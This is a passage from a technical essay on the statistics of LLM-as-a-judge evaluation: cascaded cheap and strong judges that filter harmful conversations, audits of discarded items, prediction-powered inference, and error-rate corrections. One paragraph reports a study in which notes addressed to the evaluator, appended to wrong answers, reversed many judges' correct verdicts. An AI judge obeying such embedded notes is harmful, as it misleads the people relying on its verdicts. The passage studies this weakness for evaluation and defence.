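The second factor can't exceed 1, so overall recall can't exceed the first stage's. The strong judge receives only the items that the cheap judge passes, so improving the strong judge can't recover the discarded ones.

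Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations are harmful. GPT-6 Luna screens them all and passes some to GPT-6.2 Astra, which finds 95% of the harmful ones it receives. The invented figures below show what happens when Luna passes on more conversations.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged, of 1,000 | 900 | 980 |
| Harmless conversations flagged, of 99,000 | 4,950 | 19,800 |
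| Conversations that Astra reads | 5,850 | 20,780 |
| Harmful conversations found | 855 | 931 |
| Overall recall | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| Cost at typical verdict prices | $114 | $352 |

Using Astra on every conversation would cost $1,600 and find 950 target conversations. With the strict filter, even a perfect second judge would find only 900. Loosening the filter triples the cost but is still much cheaper than using Astra on everything. Overall accuracy doesn't help choose between these settings, since a filter that discarded every conversation would be right 99% of the time.

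On HaluEval, Jev flagged 80.1% of the answers labelled as unsupported and 5.6% of those labelled as supported. If those rates held for 100,000 answers, 1% of them bad, Jev would flag 801 of the 1,000 bad answers and 5,544 good ones. A second judge that checked only the flagged answers could not raise recall above 80.1%. Jev's true recall may be higher, because in the rechecked subset, 24 of the 26 apparent errors shared by Jev and GPT-6 were on items whose labels the evidence did not support.

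Shared errors have a different effect in a filter, where two judges miss fewer bad answers in total if they miss the same ones. GPT-6 flagged 79.6% of the bad HaluEval answers. If its misses were independent of Jev's, the two stages together would find 63.8%. If GPT-6 caught only answers that Jev also caught, they would find 79.6%. But judges that miss the same answers probably also raise the same false alarms, which the second stage would then fail to remove.

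The limit on recall also applies to the Jev cascade, where the rare items are Jev's errors. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade escalated 82% of these errors to GPT-6 on RewardBench and 90% on JudgeBench. The rest never reached GPT-6, so it could not correct them.

People who misuse a model may also write text to get past the filter. Subramanian took wrong answers from two benchmarks and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts. Across the fourteen decision-only judges tested, the share ranged from 0% to 49%. The judges were comparing two answers rather than searching for harmful text, but the results show that a filter's recall on ordinary text may not hold when users try to evade it.

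### Auditing the discarded items

Items the filter wrongly discards never reach the strong judge. To estimate what was missed, people have to label a random sample of the discarded items without seeing the filter's scores, so the evaluator must keep those items until someone has drawn the sample.

The sample has to be large because misses are rare. The strict filter above discards 94,150 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, or about one in 940. A random sample of 1,000 has a 35% chance of containing none of them. If a sample of *n* discarded conversations contains no harmful ones, the share that are harmful could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For a sample of 1,000 that is 0.3%, or 282 missed conversations, so first-stage recall could be as low as 76% even if the audit found no misses.

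With 10,000 labels, the audit would find about 11 misses. The estimated total missed would then be about 104, with a range of roughly 52 to 185, which puts the filter's recall between 83% and 95%. At 60 cents per label, this audit would cost $6,000, more than fifty times the cost of running both judges. Having Astra label the sample would cost $160, but this would miss any harmful conversation that both judges label harmless.

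Sampling more heavily where misses are likely reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 10,000 of the discarded conversations scored just below the filter's threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. The evaluator could have people label 2,000 of those and 2,000 of the other 84,150. Each miss found in the first group would count as 5, because people labelled one in five, and each miss in the second would count as 42. These 4,000 labels would give an estimate about as precise as 7,600 labels on conversations drawn at random from all those discarded. The second group still needs a sample, because otherwise the audit would never find misses that scored far below the threshold.

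The conversations that the strong judge clears need an audit too. In the same example, Astra wrongly clears 45 of the 900 harmful conversations it receives. If it raises no false alarms, those 45 are among 4,995 cleared conversations, or about one in 111. Labeling a thousand of these would turn up about nine misses, compared with one in a thousand of the items that the filter discarded.

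## Statistical theory: correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

Auditors of a filter use a small labelled sample to estimate how much the cheap judge missed. Evaluators can also use such a sample to correct a model's average score. A company that blocks individual answers needs a guarantee about the verdicts, like the one in *Trust or Escalate*. But an evaluator who only wants to know what share of a model's answers are right can tolerate many wrong verdicts if the errors cancel out or someone has measured their net effect.

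### How an accurate judge reverses a ranking

In this invented example, a judge marks 1,000 answers from each of two models and is right 85% of the time on both.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 660 |
| Right answers that the judge fails | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 50 | 100 |
| Judge's agreement with the true labels | 85% | 85% |
| True score | 70% | 66% |
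| Score from the judge | 65% | 71% |

X is 4 points better than Y, but the judge puts Y 6 points ahead. Self-preference or a bias toward long answers could produce one-sided errors like these.

The bias in a model's score is the share of answers wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed. If the judge agrees with the trusted labels 85% of the time, this bias can be as large as 15 points in either direction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, point out that the gap between two models' scores can therefore be off by 30 points. An evaluator who knows only the agreement rate needs it to be above 99% to separate two models that are 2 points apart.

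A judge can also rank two models in the wrong order when both are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more. It agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, but it scores 85 because the judge marks each of those 15 extra right answers wrong.

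Real models don't overlap this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, and using its answers as the answer key substantially changed the ranking of the ten best models. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time left the ranking almost unchanged, because its random errors didn't favour any model.

A high agreement rate therefore doesn't justify running statistical tests on raw verdicts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges grading equally good groups. In one setting, the judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which most researchers would call excellent, yet the test produced a false positive about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

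### Prediction-powered inference

The true average equals the average cheap score plus the average gap between trusted and cheap scores. The first part needs no human labels, so an evaluator can calculate it on thousands of items. The second part needs labels, but a random sample is enough to estimate it. Prediction-powered inference adds the two:

estimate = average cheap score on *N* unlabelled items + average of (trusted − cheap) on *n* labelled items

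Suppose a cheap judge passes 71% of 10,000 answers from one model. People label another 200 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and pass 136 of them (68%). The judge passes 146 of the same 200 (73%), because it passes 20 that people failed and fails 10 that people passed. The judge's pass rate on these 200 is 5 points higher than people's, so subtracting 5 points from 71% gives an estimated human pass rate of 66%.

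The correction works however biased the judge is, even if nobody knows why it errs. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a judge that rewarded length scored a plain-writing version of a program 0.08 points below the original on a 25-point scale, although the plain version was actually 1.5 points better. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate put the plain version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

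The labelled items must be a random sample of the answers under evaluation, so the items a cascade escalates can't serve as the labelled set. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the labelled items, because its errors on them would then understate its errors elsewhere. He recommends at least 30 labels for each model or version.

The variance of the estimate has one term for each part:

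variance = Var(cheap) / *N* + Var(trusted − cheap) / *n*

Enough cheap verdicts can make the first term very small. Only more human labels or a better judge can reduce the second term, which depends on how much the gap varies between items. In the example, the 95% margin of error is 5.4 points, compared with 6.5 points for the 200 human labels alone.

The correction can also make the estimate less precise. If a model is right 95% of the time, its trusted labels have a variance of only 0.0475. If the judge wrongly fails 12% of the answers and wrongly passes 3%, the difference between its labels and the trusted ones has a variance of 0.142, three times as large, so the evaluator would do better to use the trusted labels alone.

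A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = trusted average + λ × (cheap average on unlabelled items − cheap average on labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is the basic correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In the example, the judge passed 73% of the labelled sample but only 71% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy and that the human average of 68% is a little too high. The weight determines how far to act on that suggestion. The best choice is:

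λ = Cov(trusted, cheap) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(cheap)]

Here that is 0.66. If ρ is the correlation between the trusted and cheap scores, the variance becomes:

variance = Var(trusted) / *n* × [1 − ρ² × *N* / (*N* + *n*)]

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error, in points | Human labels needed for that margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 68.0% | 6.5 | 200 |
| Basic correction | 66.0% | 5.4 | 287 |
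| Weighted correction | 66.7% | 5.0 | 338 |

With unlimited cheap scores, each human label is worth as much as 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. If ρ² is zero, the cheap scores add nothing. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the average gain was 1.57-fold, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that no correction can save more than half the trusted labels under these conditions:

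- The trusted label and the judge's verdict are both pass or fail.
- The evaluator has both for a random sample and only the judge's verdict for the other items, and uses no information about individual questions.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many samples.
- The judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

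The last condition describes a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at answering, which is a common situation when a new model has just overtaken the old ones. Dorner and colleagues first show that the weighted correction has the lowest variance any unbiased method can achieve here. They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Most of their proof is algebra, but the main case takes four steps:

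1. Suppose the model fails on a share *f* of the items. The trusted labels then have a variance of *f*(1 − *f*), which is less than *f*.
2. By the last condition, the judge is wrong on a share of at least *f*.
3. Sort the items into those the judge passed and those it failed. If the judge is wrong on a share *e* of one group, the trusted labels in that group have a variance of *e*(1 − *e*). As long as *e* is at most a half, this is at least *e*/2. Averaged over both groups, the variance is at least *f*/2.
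4. The judge's verdicts can explain the difference between the groups but not the variation within them. At least *f*/2 therefore remains out of a total below *f*, which is more than half.

The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance that remains, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many labels as without the judge. This limit also holds when the judge is wrong about most of one group.

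In the best case, which is unusual, the model fails on 2% of items and the judge flags all of those plus an equal number of good answers. Each human label is then worth 1.96 labels. If the model is right 85% of the time and the judge agrees with the human labels 85% of the time, with its errors split evenly between flagging good answers and missing bad ones, each label is worth only 1.2. Dorner and colleagues put the maximum at 1.125 for yes-or-no questions when the model correctly answers every question the judge does and some that the judge doesn't.

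A judge with a very high agreement rate can still be useless. If a model is right 99% of the time and a judge marks a random 1% of its answers wrong, the judge agrees with people on 98% of items and gives the right average. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, and the evaluator can't know that the average is right without estimating it from human labels.

### Savings measured in practice

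Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that several real judges could reduce the number of trusted labels needed. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, a trusted label combined with a judge was worth less than two labels used alone, and often far less, for every evaluated model except the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. They also report that earlier work with language-model judges rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50%. In 2018, researchers used an equivalent method to correct older automatic metrics and gained about 10%.

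For MMLU, the judge had to answer each question itself, so judging was as hard as answering. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, each trusted label was worth slightly more than two labels used alone when evaluating Llama 3 70B, but still less than two when evaluating the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### When the limit does not apply

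If the judge makes only ε times as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from 2 to 2/ε. For example, if a model fails on 30% of questions and a strong judge is wrong on 3% of its verdicts, the ceiling is 20. If the judge's errors are evenly split, the actual factor is about 7, so the evaluator could use 86% fewer labels.

A judge can reach that accuracy if it is much stronger than the model or has an easier task. A reference answer makes the task easier, as it did for Jev on JudgeBench, and so does running the code. A specialised judge trained on many labelled examples may also avoid the limit.

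Pairwise comparisons of closely matched models usually fall outside it too, because a win rate near 50% is lower than most judges' agreement with people. The savings can still be small. If two models are exactly even and the judge errs equally often in each direction, ρ = 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the agreement rate. At 70% agreement, about GPT-4's rate for closely matched models on MT-Bench, the evaluator saves at most 16% of the labels. Saving half the labels requires 85.4% agreement.

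Newer judges don't necessarily reach that figure. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human preferences in a set of chatbot comparisons. That rate would save about 13% of the human labels when the two chatbots are evenly matched. The paper describes a classifier trained to predict which of the judge's verdicts people would agree with, so that an evaluator can leave out the doubtful ones.

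### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive ratings

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many items to judge and what share of them people should label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share. Every item gets a cheap rating at cost *c*, and a random share *p* also gets an expensive one at cost *h*. If MSE is the average squared difference between the two ratings, the rule is:

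*p* = √[(*c*/*h*) × MSE / (Var(expensive) − MSE)]

For pass-or-fail ratings, the MSE is the share of items on which the two raters disagree. If the MSE exceeds *h*/(*h* + *c*) times the variance of the expensive ratings, the rule is to spend the whole budget on the expensive rater.

The table applies the rule to a $120 budget, with human labels at 60 cents each and the 68% pass rate from the earlier example. The disagreement rates are assumptions.

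| Cheap judge | Price per verdict, in cents | Disagreement with people | Share labelled by people | Items judged | Human labels | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 200 | 200 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 | 15% | 2.7% | 7,264 | 198 | 5.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.6 | 15% | 24% | 741 | 180 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.6 | 10% | 15% | 1,128 | 170 | 5.2 |

In the Luna plan, nearly all the money pays for human labels, and Luna's verdicts cost less than $2. Astra is worth its higher price only if it agrees with people clearly more often than Luna does.

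The evaluator can improve the estimate further by labelling more of the items the judge is likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of labelling an item should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. If the judge is wrong on 1% of easy items and 25% of hard ones, people should label hard items five times as often (√0.25 / √0.01). As in the audit of the filter, the evaluator then weights each gap between the judge's verdict and the human label by the inverse of the item's chance of being labelled. Every item must have some chance of being labelled, even when the judge is confident.

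Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating GPT-4 Turbo's win rate over Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. The method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone. The absolute saving was small, because the expensive rater alone needs at most 100 ratings to reach that error. The expensive rater was itself a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had trained the cheap rater to predict its ratings. Human votes would probably be harder to predict.

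The rule also needs numbers that an evaluator doesn't have at the start, such as the disagreement rate. For the 40% result, the researchers took these numbers from comparisons of other models. When they instead used the first 200 expensive ratings to estimate them, the improvement was smaller. On the ordinary Chatbot Arena questions, choosing items by difficulty was little better than random sampling, because the judge's estimated uncertainty varied little from question to question.

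*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides the further adjustment needed when a leaderboard uses earlier votes to choose which models to compare.

### Correcting for known error rates

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works from the judge's error rates. Let *q*₁ be the share of right answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails (its specificity). If the model's true score is θ, the judge's pass rate *p* will be:

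*p* = θ × *q*₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *q*₀)

Solving for the true score gives:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. This judge gives a score of 60% to a model whose true score is 50%, and 84% to a model whose true score is 90%. The correction formula turns the 60% back into (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%.

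The denominator is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by *J*, a weak judge magnifies every error in the other numbers. With *m*₁ labelled right answers and *m*₀ labelled wrong ones, the variance is approximately:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Researchers often report only the first term, which treats the error rates as known exactly, and they also omit the division by *J*². In the example, with 10,000 unlabelled answers and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the full formula gives a margin of 9.1 points. The error-rate correction removes the bias, but its estimate is less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone, which would have a margin of 6.9 points. Using the same labels with the weighted correction would give a margin of 5.5 points.

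Lee and colleagues recommend a small adjustment to the interval, which includes adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labelled answers before calculating the rates. Without it, a judge that made no mistakes in a small sample would appear perfect. On Chatbot Arena comparisons of six models, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

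In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, unless the judge is perfect, even basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. They tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the weighted correction and 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction. But the 41 to 49 labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, probably added nothing in this test.

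### Reusing error rates for another model

The error-rate correction may let an evaluator reuse old labels for a new model. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each model, because the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels changes with the share of right answers. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction remains unbiased for a better or worse model if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they can do even when the share of right answers changes.

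They often do change, as Li found with coding agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's lead in points.

| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Weighted correction, with labels for each model |
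|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the corrected lead is the raw lead divided by *J*, so the correction can enlarge a wrong ranking but never reverse it. In biology, the judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing the raw lead of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33.0 in the table. Its 95% interval was −49.3 to −19.4, so the result looked conclusive.

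In biology, the weighted correction correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. With a judge this weak, the correction relies almost entirely on the human labels, so the labelled sample most likely favoured Gemma by chance.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* separately for each model, with intervals, and stating whether the models shared labels. A clear difference in *J* between models is a reason not to share labels, but the lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.
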